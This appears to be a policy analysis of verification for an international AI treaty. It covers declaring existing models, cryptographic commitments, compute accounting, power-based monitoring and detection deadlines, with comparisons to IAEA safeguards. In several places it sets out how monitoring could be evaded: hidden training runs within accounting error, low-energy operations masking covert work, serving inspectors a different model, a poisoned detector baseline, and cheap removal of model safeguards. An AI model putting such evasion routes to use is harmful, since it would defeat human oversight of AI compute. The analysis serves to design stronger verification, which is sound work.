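If there were credible evidence of a violation elsewhere, the coalition could order a *challenge inspection*, and the country concerned would have to open the site within 24 hours. The order would require consensus on an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. A companion version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, would instead let a majority of a 15-member council decide.

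### What the draft leaves out

The only limit specific to older models is the cap on training them further. The cap is 10²³ operations, less than a fifth of the number Meta used to train its largest LLaMA model. Owners could keep running their old models on monitored chips. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models whose training had exceeded 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of them, so Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people using them, but feasible to stop anyone from changing them substantially.

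Neither version of the draft requires a list of existing models or of who holds them. No article specifically restricts copying, selling or publishing weights. The agency may demand tests of models from declared training, but the article on testing does not cover older ones. A country that withdraws must give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment during a 12-month notice period. It must also help certify that it can no longer deploy models above the limits, but the draft does not mention the weights, which the country could keep on drives.

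It is also unclear whether successive training runs on the same old model count toward one total. If each run counts separately, a developer could train the model with 9 × 10²² operations, stop, and apply to do the same again. Counting the runs together would require inspectors to know which model each run started from.

An appendix on how governments might work up to the agreement comes closer to a declaration of models. Under its scenario, the United States and China would confidentially tell each other once a year about their most consequential AI systems, including each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, but not its weights or algorithms. Other countries might report how many models they had above an agreed size.

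The draft treaty leaves old models off the register partly because Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is making a new model than to verify that an old one is not doing dangerous work.

### What would belong on a list of models

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the warships that countries had to scrap. A similar list of AI models would first need a rule for what counts as one model.

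A size threshold, such as 10²⁴ training operations, would keep the list of declared models short, but each large training run also produces many checkpoints. A 90-day run that saves its weights every six hours makes 360. The early ones are nearly useless, but the last few perform almost as well as the finished model. If states had to declare only finished models, a state could lawfully leave a checkpoint from the final day off the list. Negotiators might require states to declare every surviving checkpoint from, say, the second half of a run.

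Altered versions, such as the many variants of Qwen, are even more numerous, so the list would have to name the parent model and cover its descendants by a general rule. One option is to require a separate entry only when someone trains a model further with more than 10²² operations, the draft's reporting limit. That would miss some important changes, such as stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's model, which the House committee thought would take only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. If a chip-hour costs $2.50, $5,000 buys 2,000 chip-hours, or about 3 × 10²¹ operations, which is less than a third of the limit.

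Each entry would also have to list everyone who holds the model. Besides the developer, this could include cloud companies, customers with their own copies, backup stores and government laboratories such as Los Alamos. The number of copies in use may change by the hour as a company moves work between machines, so a list of sites and the people responsible for them would stay accurate longer than a count of copies. For an open-weight model, the list of holders would be incomplete from the start.

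### Committing to a list without revealing it

Governments may refuse to tell a rival even the names of their secret models. Arms control specialists have worked on a similar problem with nuclear warheads. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) notes that most states remain reluctant to declare what they have. The proposed remedy is a *cryptographic commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) traces its use in arms control to 1990, when the physicist Richard Garwin suggested it for declaring NATO and Soviet conventional forces.

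*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines a commitment by two properties. It is *hiding*, because it reveals nothing about its contents, and *binding*, because nobody can feasibly open it later to show something else. A state could make one for each model with the same kind of hash function that identifies exact copies of files:

c = H(r, s, m)

Here m is the model's entry, including its name, size, holders and the hash of its weights file. The state picks a long random number, r, and keeps it secret, and the inspectors supply another random number, s. H is the hash function, and the state hands over only the result, c. With a common type of hash function, c is 256 bits (32 bytes) long, even if the model fills several terabytes. To open the entry later, the state reveals m and r, and the inspectors repeat the calculation and compare the result with c.

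Without the state's random number, a foreign intelligence agency with a stolen copy of the model could guess the entry, hash it and check whether the result was on the list. The inspectors' number shows that the state made the commitment after receiving that number. The entry, including the hash of the weights, must have existed by the day the state hands over c.

A state with many models can combine its commitments into a *Merkle tree*. It hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one number is left. That number commits the state to the whole list. If the list has 1,024 entries, the state can prove that an entry is on the list by revealing it and ten other hashes, while keeping the other 1,023 entries secret.

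### Why an omitted model leaves no gap

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes such a tree for North Korea, which might fear that a full list of its nuclear sites would become a target list. The tree has an entry for every point on a grid covering the country, even if the entry records that nothing is there. The points are one minute of latitude and longitude apart, 151,200 in all. If the United States suspects a secret site, it names the coordinates and North Korea opens that entry. Either the entry lists the site, or North Korea has already declared the place empty, which inspectors can go and check.

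If a state commits to nine models and leaves out a tenth, inspectors can open all nine entries and find each one correct. Because a model has no coordinates, they cannot identify where on the list the tenth should be unless they already have the file or at least a good description of it.

Negotiators could instead build a grid like the North Korean one from computing time, with one entry for each declared cluster in each week. A grid covering 1,000 clusters over three years would have 156,000 entries, about as many as the map of North Korea. Inspectors who suspected a secret training run could then name the cluster and the week. The grid would not help them find an extra copy of a model or a run on hidden chips.

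A matching hash also does not show that the entry describes the file truthfully. A state could commit to a weak checkpoint and label it as its best model. To catch this, inspectors would have to test the file and, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests, confirm that the weights they test are the ones in use.

An altered model will not match its entry either, because its hash is different. An honest owner can show where the new version came from by opening the original entry and repeating the changes. *Training Witnesses* (2026) sketches a different kind of fingerprint that a verifier could link to a checkpoint by geometric comparison. But the developer has to record these fingerprints during training, so they would not exist for most older models or for a model that a state kept secret.

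### Evidence of a missing model

Inspectors would have to look for omissions in other ways, as they did in South Africa and North Korea. Most of the available evidence concerns training, which uses many chips and people, and much less of it would reveal an extra copy.

Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of chip sales records from manufacturers and distributors to estimate roughly how much training a country could have done. But they also estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million high-end chips into China, which the ordinary records would miss. Records of storage drive purchases would be almost useless for detecting copies, because every data centre buys drives.

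A cluster's usage logs are more informative. They may show which job ran on which chips and for how long, and storage logs may show that someone read out a whole weights file. However, the operator writes these logs and can edit or delete them, and it may have had no duty to keep them before the treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes inspectors checking past training against logs from a sample of chips, but concludes that the method needs research and development.

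Power records are harder to falsify if they come from a separate electricity company. One H100, a common high-end AI chip, draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. Inspectors used electricity records in South Africa, and they could similarly use a cluster's electricity bills to contradict a claim that it stood idle. The bills would not show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions, or whether anyone had copied a file, because copying uses too little power to notice.

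Anyone can detect an undeclared model that a company sells to the public by asking it questions and comparing its answers with those of the declared models. Baker and colleagues point out that this method misses models that a government uses in private, for example in cyberattacks. A dishonest operator might also recognise the inspectors by their questions or network addresses and give them answers from a different model. Nor can the method show that a model is a second copy, because an exact copy gives the same kinds of answers as the original.

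People who worked on a model may know about a secret run or a secret copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that interviews and whistleblower programmes will work well and notes that they have strong precedents. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. If each person who knows has an independent 1 per cent chance of telling, a secret shared by 100 people has a 63 per cent chance of getting out, while a copy known to three people has a 3 per cent chance of being revealed. Both figures are probably too high, because a government would choose people it trusted.

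Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview a substantial share. But their proposal would let a researcher's own government oversee the interview, and few witnesses would expose a state secret in front of one of that state's officials. The proposed protections for whistleblowers are stronger. Confidentiality agreements could not stop anyone from reporting a violation, and other countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The draft expressly protects people who report falsified declarations, but this would not cover someone who knew of an undeclared old model, because the draft does not require anyone to declare such models.

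Intelligence agencies might learn of a secret run or copy from an intercepted message or an informant. Scher and colleagues think agencies can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 high-end chips, but a drive in a safe is much smaller. Agencies may also be unwilling to share their evidence. A suspected state can object to such evidence, as North Korea did, and under the MIRI draft China or the United States could veto the inspection.

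### A state that declares nine of its ten models

Suppose a state has owned 30,000 AI chips for three years and has used them to train ten large models, but declares only nine. Training the undeclared model took 10²⁵ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, that is about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 10,000 chips.

The inspectors open the nine entries on the list, hash the nine files, test the models and find nothing wrong. Then they count the chips and find all 30,000, because training a model does not use up chips.

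Next the inspectors add up the chips' work. Over three years, 30,000 chips can supply 788 million chip-hours, and the missing run accounts for 0.9 per cent of that. If the inspectors can reconstruct the total only to within 1 per cent, the run falls within the margin of error, much as 8 kilograms of plutonium can at Rokkasho. Monthly records make the run far easier to detect, because it occupied a third of the state's chips for 29 days. If the logs are gone, electricity bills may still show that the chips were busy.

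The state now has to explain that month. It might say that the chips were serving customers, and the inspectors could ask to see the accounts. Or it might say that the training run failed and that staff deleted the weights, which would be hard to disprove. South Africa could show inspectors the uranium from its dismantled bombs, but inspectors have nothing to measure when a model has been deleted, or when someone has moved it to a drive in another city. The state could also produce an early checkpoint and claim that training had stopped there, though the inspectors might notice that the checkpoint was too weak for the amount of computing the chips had done.

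The inspectors now have good evidence that the declaration is incomplete, but they do not have the model. To make further progress, they need information from someone who worked on it. A month-long run on 10,000 chips might involve a hundred people, and the inspectors know which month to ask about.

Inspectors have far less evidence if the state stole its tenth model from a foreign company. The state didn't train that model, so its chip-hours, electricity bills and staff records all fit the nine declared models. The theft may have left traces in the company's network logs, if the company kept them and is willing to share them. Otherwise the inspectors depend on an informant or on catching the state using the model. They would have the same difficulty if the state declared all ten models but hid a second copy of one.

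### Permitting old models

The MIRI draft avoids much of this by letting everyone keep their existing models. If possession is legal, a state has less reason to hide a model, and inspectors can concentrate on chips and new training. Governments made a similar choice in 1963. *When the world's at stake*, an article in War on the Rocks, recounts how negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests and settled for one that excluded underground tests, which would have needed the most intrusive checks. The superpowers continued to test underground, and in 1974 they agreed to limit the size of those explosions.

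Because the draft permits old models, a developer that secretly trained a model above the limit after the agreement took effect would also have a reason to pass it off as an older one. The draft does not explain how anyone would prove a model's age.

A list of hashes could settle which models count as existing, even if the list was incomplete. On the treaty's first day, each state would commit to every model it wanted to keep by listing the model's hash. Inspectors would treat any other model as new unless its owner could show that it descended from a listed one or that its weights were already public. A state could not list meaningless hashes and match models to them later, because the commitments are binding. It could still run an unlisted model in secret but could not use it openly, so an honest state would have good reason to make its list complete.

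A developer could also get around the cap on further training by distillation, which means training a new model on an old model's answers. Because the result would count as a new model, the developer could apply to use up to 10²⁴ operations, ten times the limit for retraining the old model directly. Inspectors would see the training data and could refuse the application if they recognised that the data came from the old model.

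Permitting old models makes sense only if they are reasonably safe. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that the models of the time did not obviously seem able to do much to advance work on superintelligence. They accept that once a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control its use as well as new training. An agreement on the draft's terms that took effect now would still let people use Zhipu's model, which can reportedly build cyberattack tools. A list could not bring back weights that are already public, but inspectors could at least use it to identify which unpublished models of similar strength to ask about.

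## Significant quantities and detection deadlines for copyable models

Inspectors checking an AI treaty would need to know how large a violation they must be able to catch, and how soon. The IAEA has set numbers for both, based on what a state needs to build a bomb. Negotiators could reason about AI models in the same way but would get very different answers.

### How the IAEA chose its numbers

The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kilograms. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6.1 kilograms, but the IAEA's figure also allows for the metal that is always lost in manufacturing. According to Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, the agency cites a 1967 United Nations document as its source. In 1977, technical experts advising the agency recommended values for both significant quantities and detection times. Cochran (2005),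 in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, notes that the experts offered these values as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

The detection times depend on *conversion time*, which is how long a state would need to turn a material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA assumes that the state already has the necessary workshops, has practised on substitute metals, and has made and tested every other part of the weapon. The estimate leaves out the time to transport the diverted material and assemble the bomb. The IAEA uses these estimates to set its *timeliness goals*, the periods within which inspectors aim to detect a diversion.

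| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unused fuel, powders or scrap | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in spent fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

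Spent fuel has a longer deadline because a state must first extract the plutonium from it, and low-enriched uranium has the longest because it needs further enrichment. The agency may also allow itself more time in a country where it has concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

The quantities and deadlines together determine how often inspectors visit. Inspectors aim to come often enough that a state cannot divert a significant quantity between inspections (Moore 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). Halving the significant quantity for plutonium would therefore roughly double the number of inspections.

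### Whether 8 kilograms is too much

Cochran and Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wanted the IAEA to cut its figures to 1 kilogram of plutonium and 3 kilograms of uranium-235. They estimated that the Nagasaki design would explode with the force of about 1,000 tons of TNT with only 3 kilograms of plutonium. A more sophisticated design could produce the same explosion with 1 kilogram. The United States had tested a bomb with only 1 to 2 kilograms in 1951. Cochran and Paine also objected to the allowance for manufacturing losses, because a state can recover much of the scrap and can divert material from several places.

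The IAEA hardly disputed the physics. In 1994 a spokesman acknowledged that the agency had known for some time that its figures were too high, but said member states set them. He thought accounting for smaller amounts could easily double the $68 million a year the agency then spent on inspections. In its formal reply, the agency said repeated reviews had found too little reason to change the values, given costs and the availability of weapons technology. It added that inspectors have some chance of detecting a diversion of any size. In 2021, according to Al Jazeera's *Iran nuclear deal*, the agency likewise said its methods could detect diversions smaller than a significant quantity.

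As critics point out, a state can make a bomb with less than 8 kilograms, and the US Energy Department uses a figure of 4. But a lower target would not make the instruments more accurate. Measurement error at Rokkasho already keeps the annual balance from reliably revealing a loss of 8 kilograms, so a target of 1 kilogram would be even harder to meet. The IAEA's figure is a compromise between what a bomb requires and what governments will pay to check.

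Cochran also criticises the deadlines. He accepts 7 to 10 days as a reasonable estimate for converting metal into bomb parts, since Los Alamos apparently made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A one-month detection goal therefore lets a state finish the parts before inspectors notice anything. He considers even a month too short for diplomacy to stop a state, because the agency's staff must first report to its board, and the board to the UN Security Council. Limited money and resistance from governments have kept inspections less frequent than the goals require.

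### Why one copy is a significant quantity

The IAEA reckons that a state may be able to make ten bombs with 80 kilograms of plutonium but only one with 8 kilograms. Ten copies of a model are little more useful than one, because anyone who has one copy can make the other nine. The extra copies mainly protect against losing the original. If a treaty bans possession of a dangerous model, the significant quantity is therefore a single copy.

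Inspectors have a harder task with models than with plutonium. The IAEA might detect a small diversion of plutonium and is more likely to detect a large one. A state that steals a model has no reason to take a second copy, so it never has to commit a larger violation that would be easier to detect.

Negotiators also could not define the significant quantity in terabytes. Rounding the weights of Kimi K3 to four bits each shrinks the file from 5.6 terabytes to 1.4, but it is still largely the same model. A small model trained for cyberattacks could be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertising. The treaty would have to specify which abilities make a model dangerous, much as the IAEA treats highly enriched uranium differently from ordinary reactor fuel.

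### What a copy can do with 16, 1,000 or 100,000 chips

Quantity matters again when someone runs the model. A computer can use one copy of the weights in its memory to work on many tasks at once, and each running task is an *instance* of the model. How many instances can run, and how fast, depends on the chips.

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In May 2026, NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, published measurements for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, running on eight NVIDIA H200 chips. In one test, the chips handled 128 requests at once, each with about 8,000 tokens to read and about 1,000 to write. Each chip processed about 1,053 tokens a second. That figure appears to include reading and writing, so about a ninth of it, or 117 tokens a second, was new text. At that rate, each chip would write about 10 million tokens in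 24 hours.

Converting tokens into human work is much less certain. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes that replacing one worker takes 57.6 million written tokens a month, or about 2.9 million per eight-hour day. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* suggests a benchmark between the low millions and the low tens of millions of tokens per workday. The table uses 2.9 million and a more cautious 20 million. It also assumes that the chips run day and night at the measured speed, that output rises in proportion to the number of chips, and that the model can do the work.

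| Chips | Instances at once | Tokens written per day | Workers, at 2.9 million tokens a day | Workers, at 20 million tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 160 million | 56 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 16,000 | 10 billion | 3,500 | 500 |
| 100,000 | 1.6 million | 1 trillion | 350,000 | 50,000 |

Another estimate is somewhat higher. In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed estimates that half an hour on an H100 chip can replace an hour of expert labour. At that rate, 16 chips running day and night would do the work of 96 people.

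All these figures apply only to tasks the model can already do. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI had enough computing power for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. If a model cannot find a particular kind of software flaw, running 1,000 instances may not help much.

Better chips also make each instance faster. In NVIDIA's test, an instance wrote only about 8 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* gives 50 tokens a second per user on a newer chip, which also handled more text in total. Better software also raises throughput. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek-V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports that throughput on one type of chip rose from about 2,200 tokens a second in April 2026 to 11,200 in June, with no loss of speed for each user. A small cluster might not be able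 to use all the same techniques. If it could, a treaty limit of 16 chips would have allowed as much work in June as 80 chips did in April.

### What a 16-chip limit would let through

Under the MIRI draft, clusters with no more computing power than 16 H100 chips go unmonitored. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so monitoring would affect few individuals. Scher and colleagues chose the limit mainly to control training. Under somewhat optimistic assumptions, 16 chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations, at which training requires approval, and two years to reach 10²⁴, at which the draft bans it. Scher and colleagues considered a lower limit of eight chips but expect even the 16-chip limit to be hard to enforce.

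At the same speed, 16 chips would take 73 days to reach 10²³ operations, the draft's cap on further training of old models. Removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model would take about 2,000 chip-hours, or five days on 16 chips, based on the House committee's estimate. Neither project would require a declared facility, though the longer one would break the treaty's training rules.

Owners could also run an existing model on these chips without any monitoring. Lambda, a cloud computing company, measured a smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, generating 1,262 tokens a second on a server with eight H100s. Two such servers, exactly at the draft's limit, would generate 218 million tokens a day, or the work of about 76 people at 2.9 million tokens each per day. If the model could build cyberattack tools, that output would be enough for a sustained campaign against many targets.

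Some harms would require less output than 16 chips can produce. A single instance running at 8 tokens a second could write 100,000 words of advice on making a weapon in under five hours. No practical limit on the number of chips would prevent this if the model could run on a permitted cluster.

The draft also limits a cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes, which restricts the choice of model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would fit, since it ran on eight H200s with about 1,128 gigabytes in total. Kimi K3 at four bits per weight would not fit, although its owner could shrink it further or keep part of it in slower memory. The limit would also allow only nine H200s instead of 16, reducing the 56 workers in the table to about 32.

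A determined cheat could use many small clusters. Training a large model on separate clusters is difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but separate copies of a finished model can work independently. Sixty offices with 16 chips each could therefore do nearly as much as a data centre with 1,000. The draft forbids splitting up a cluster to avoid monitoring, but inspectors would still have to find the offices.

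### What a limit of thousands of chips would let through

Baker and colleagues set a much higher threshold. They focus on computing that would occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months, which covers training leading models and running them for very large numbers of people. Monitoring smaller users would be more intrusive, and methods that rely on samples and estimates might not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise.

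Suppose a treaty set the limit at 3,000 chips for three months, or about 6.5 million chip-hours. A state could run a forbidden model on 1,000 chips for those three months and stay well below the limit. By the less cautious estimate in the table, these chips would do the work of 3,500 people, enough for a large disinformation campaign or attacks on thousands of computer networks. The state could also use 100,000 chips for a single day, which would take only 2.4 million chip-hours, and the model could do as much work that day as 350,000 people. A treaty that limited total computing would therefore also need to limit how much a state could use at once.

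Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which set thresholds. Besides the MIRI draft, two proposals would license clusters faster than the equivalent of about 100 H100s and 1,000 H100s, respectively. Koopmanschap and Barten find that a hidden site with 10,000 chips would probably show up in satellite images because of its large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips would have cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips could fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive outward sign. If a state actively hid its chips, inspectors could not confidently rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

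A treaty with a 16-chip limit would therefore depend heavily on honest declarations, sales records and informants. A limit in the thousands would be easier to check but would permit much more harm. Negotiators would have to revise any limit as models became more efficient. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same control over training, a 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after a year, unless the draft's ban on research slowed this progress.

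### From copying a model to causing harm

An AI treaty could set its deadlines as the IAEA does, by estimating how long a well-prepared state would take. The state would already have chips, software and trained staff. The time available for stopping it would be:

time available = copying + loading + adapting + doing harm

Copying a one-terabyte model takes between 80 seconds and about two hours on common connections. Loading it means moving the weights from storage into the chips' memory, which takes about 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second and less with faster storage. The time needed to adapt the model depends on what the state has copied. The table assumes 1,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is less than half the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

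| Starting point | Work still needed | Minimum computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Finished model without safeguards | Loading | Minutes |
| Finished model with safeguards | 2,000 chip-hours to remove them | 2 hours |
| Older model | 10²³ operations of further training | 3 days |
| Chips but no model | 10²⁵ operations of new training | 9.5 months |

Real projects would take longer, because staff have to prepare data, test the result and fix mistakes. But a state that starts with any of the finished models could be ready in less than the 7 to 10 days that the IAEA allows for converting plutonium metal. Only a state that has to train a new model faces a delay comparable to the time needed to enrich reactor fuel for a bomb.

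The time needed to do harm varies most. A model might break into a poorly defended network within hours. If it advised someone on building a biological weapon, it could finish its part in an afternoon. The person might then need months to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. Police might still stop the attack during those months, but inspectors watching AI chips would have little left to detect.

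### When detection can still come in time

A detection deadline is useful only if it leaves governments enough time to respond to a violation. A long training run can meet this condition. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations takes about 29 days on 10,000 chips, so inspectors who checked the chips weekly would have roughly three weeks left to stop it. Governments could cut the power and leave the state with an unfinished model. On 100,000 chips, the same run might take three days, and a weekly check could miss it. Large clusters therefore need continuous monitoring, just as large plutonium plants need more frequent material balances.

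Inspectors can also be useful after a state has started running a forbidden model on a large scale. If they find 100,000 chips running the model after a week, they can prevent most of the work the state had planned for the rest of the year. The chips are also hard to remove before inspectors arrive. The MIRI draft allows 24 hours' warning before a challenge inspection, which is enough time to copy a model and carry away the drive but too little to move 10,000 chips unnoticed.

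No inspection schedule can reliably prevent harm from a copied model that is already running on a few chips. A monthly inspection would usually come too late, and even an immediate alarm might not help if the transfer took 80 seconds. Recovering a stolen drive would not end the threat, because the thief could have made another copy.

Late detection still has some value. A government that learns of the theft can warn likely targets, and software companies can use their own copy of the model to find and fix weaknesses that the stolen copy might exploit. Baker and colleagues expect governments to need such defences eventually, because cheaper chips and better algorithms will give many more people access to today's leading abilities. They think verification could give governments time to understand and prepare for new abilities before they spread.

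Inspectors would do better to look for the slower steps that come before copying. The IAEA already plans its work for each state around *acquisition paths*, the sequences of steps by which the state could obtain material for a bomb, and tries to catch a state at any point along them. For AI, the slow steps are training the original model and assembling enough chips to run it at scale. The MIRI draft would require 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips between sites, which would give inspectors a chance to track the chips. But someone who stole a finished model and already owned 16 chips would not need to train a model or move any chips.

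## Accounting for chip-hours instead of mass

Copying a model's weights does not copy the chips needed to train or run it, and each chip can do only a limited amount of computing in an hour. Baker and colleagues therefore base their approach on *compute accounting*, in which inspectors work out how much computing a country's known chips could have done, then check that its declared work accounts for nearly all of it. This is the leading proposal for an AI equivalent of the material balances used to track plutonium.

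### Why count chips

Baker and colleagues compared chips with the other resources that AI developers need. They looked for a resource that has few uses outside large-scale AI, so that inspectors would not have to examine unrelated businesses, and that is bulky enough to be hard to hide. High-end AI chips meet both criteria fairly well. Training data and algorithms take up almost no space and are as easy to copy as weights. Power stations are hard to hide, but most of their electricity goes to customers who have nothing to do with AI. Data centres vary widely in how much water they use for cooling, and some use hardly any.

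Inspectors can count chips one by one, as they count fuel assemblies at a reactor. But they have to estimate how much work the chips do, much as they estimate the amount of plutonium in a solution.

### The balance

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work took place as described, that this work obeys the rules, that declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large collection of chips is missing from the declarations. A state needs to defeat the inspectors at only one of these tasks, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest part. Compute accounting is a way of looking for other work in declared data centres:

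unexplained work = chip capacity × time − verified declared work

The usual unit is the chip-hour, which cloud companies already use for billing. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a data centre would have to show that its unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation, so the number does not have to be zero.

The equation resembles the one for material unaccounted for (MUF), but each term behaves differently.

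| Plutonium balance | Compute balance | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory plus additions | Chip capacity × time | Plutonium remains for the next period, while unused chip-hours are lost |
| Removals plus closing inventory | Verified declared work | Inspectors can weigh plutonium again, but have to repeat a computation to check it |
| MUF | Unexplained work | Idle time and inefficiency add to the remainder even if nobody is cheating |

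A data centre's capacity sets only an upper limit on the chip-hours it uses. A store that should hold 400 kilograms of plutonium must hold about that much, but a data centre capable of 400 chip-hours of work may lawfully do 250. Its chips may sit idle during repairs or when demand is low. If 100,000 chips were idle for a fifth of the year, the unused capacity would be about 175 million chip-hours. Inspectors therefore have to verify idle time as well as work, or a state could report chips as idle while using them for a secret project.

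Baker and colleagues note that chips may achieve from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of their theoretical maximum, depending on the task, hardware and software. Two data centres with the same chips can therefore be busy for the same number of hours and do very different amounts of useful work.

Opening the equipment can also settle a plutonium discrepancy years later, as happened at Cadarache, but it can't reveal a missing chip-hour. Inspectors could ask the operator for an explanation, investigate one data centre more closely or demand that it switch off its chips in the meantime, but they would depend on records for past work.

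Where one company owns the chips and another uses them, inspectors could compare both companies' records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate each customer's computing as peak speed × utilisation × active time × number of chips, and compare the total with the hours they billed. Cloud companies would also have to share information, since a customer could split a large project among several of them.

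### What a 3 per cent error could hide

Suppose a state has 100,000 registered chips, which can supply 876 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors can account for all but 3 per cent of these hours, about 26 million remain unexplained. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, so the unexplained hours would be enough for roughly nine such runs. The comparison is loose because DeepSeek used a different chip, the H800, and its figure left out earlier experiments.

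The 3 per cent is an assumption for this example. If it were a standard deviation, like the IAEA's reference values for plutonium, the smallest violation that inspectors could reliably detect would be about 86 million chip-hours. Inspectors would have to account for all but 0.3 per cent of the chip-hours to bring the unexplained hours below a single V3 run.

Closing the balance more often helps less than it does at a plutonium plant. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, about 2 per cent of the 100,000 in this example. A hidden run of that size would stay within a 3 per cent margin whether the balance was closed monthly, weekly or hourly.

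A separate balance for each group of chips would help more. Chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly, so the hidden run would normally occupy one closely connected group, and nearly all of that group's hours would be unexplained. To avoid this, the operator would have to take a little time from many groups and claim that their declared work had run slowly. Baker and colleagues likewise expect finer measurements to reduce the error, although such measurements require many more instruments.

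### Estimating how hard the chips worked

Counting active hours is fairly easy. Baker and colleagues suggest metering each server's electricity supply and protecting the meters with cameras and tamper-evident casings. Inspectors would also look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. Establishing what the chips did during those hours is much harder.

Inspectors could assume that the operator worked efficiently and divide the number of operations in the declared work by the number a chip should perform in an hour. Suppose a state declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations on chips with a theoretical maximum of 10¹⁵ operations a second. The run takes 6.9 million chip-hours at 40 per cent of the maximum and 5.6 million at 50 per cent. If inspectors allow 6.9 million chip-hours but the state achieved 50 per cent, it has nearly 1.4 million left for secret work. If they allow only 5.6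 million and the state achieved 40 per cent, nearly 1.4 million chip-hours of legitimate work look suspicious.

Baker and colleagues would assume an efficiency close to the best achievable in practice, and help honest operators reach it. They point out that training already commonly achieves around 50 per cent efficiency, so an operator cannot gain much from a secret improvement.

Inspectors can also estimate computation from power consumption, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested this on the A100, an older NVIDIA chip. The energy per operation varied about 25-fold, depending on the format of the numbers, their values and where the chip stored them. Even within one common format, it varied by a factor of two. An operator can therefore do its declared work with low-energy operations, let inspectors assume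 that the work used more energy, and use the difference for undeclared computation.

In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chips' declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a number format that runs twice as fast. Real operators may not be able to reach this upper limit, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of capacity. The limit fell as low as 0.059 only with further restrictions, such as letting inspectors repeat the declared work under observed conditions. On 100,000 chips, that is still 52 million chip-hours a year, twice the amount left unexplained in the 3 per cent example.

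Inspectors can learn more from the pattern of the electric current than from its total. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 chip and recorded the current during permitted work. A detector based only on those recordings flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within ordinary use of a model, typically within three seconds. Kimpson notes that some earlier detectors, built from examples of forbidden training, did much worse against disguises not included in those examples, and one caught only 43 per cent.

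This result is promising, but it comes from one chip and a very small model. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The method also depends on honest initial recordings. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of a problem.

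### Re-running a sample of the declared work

The balance subtracts only work that inspectors have verified, so they need a way to check what the operator says its chips did. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors repeat a small random sample of the work. For a training run, the operator keeps the checkpoints, the data and the code. Inspectors pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random, retrain from the earlier one and check whether they get the later one. For inference, they pick past questions and check whether the declared model gives the recorded answers. Many scientific simulations also save their state at intervals, so inspectors could test these in the same way.

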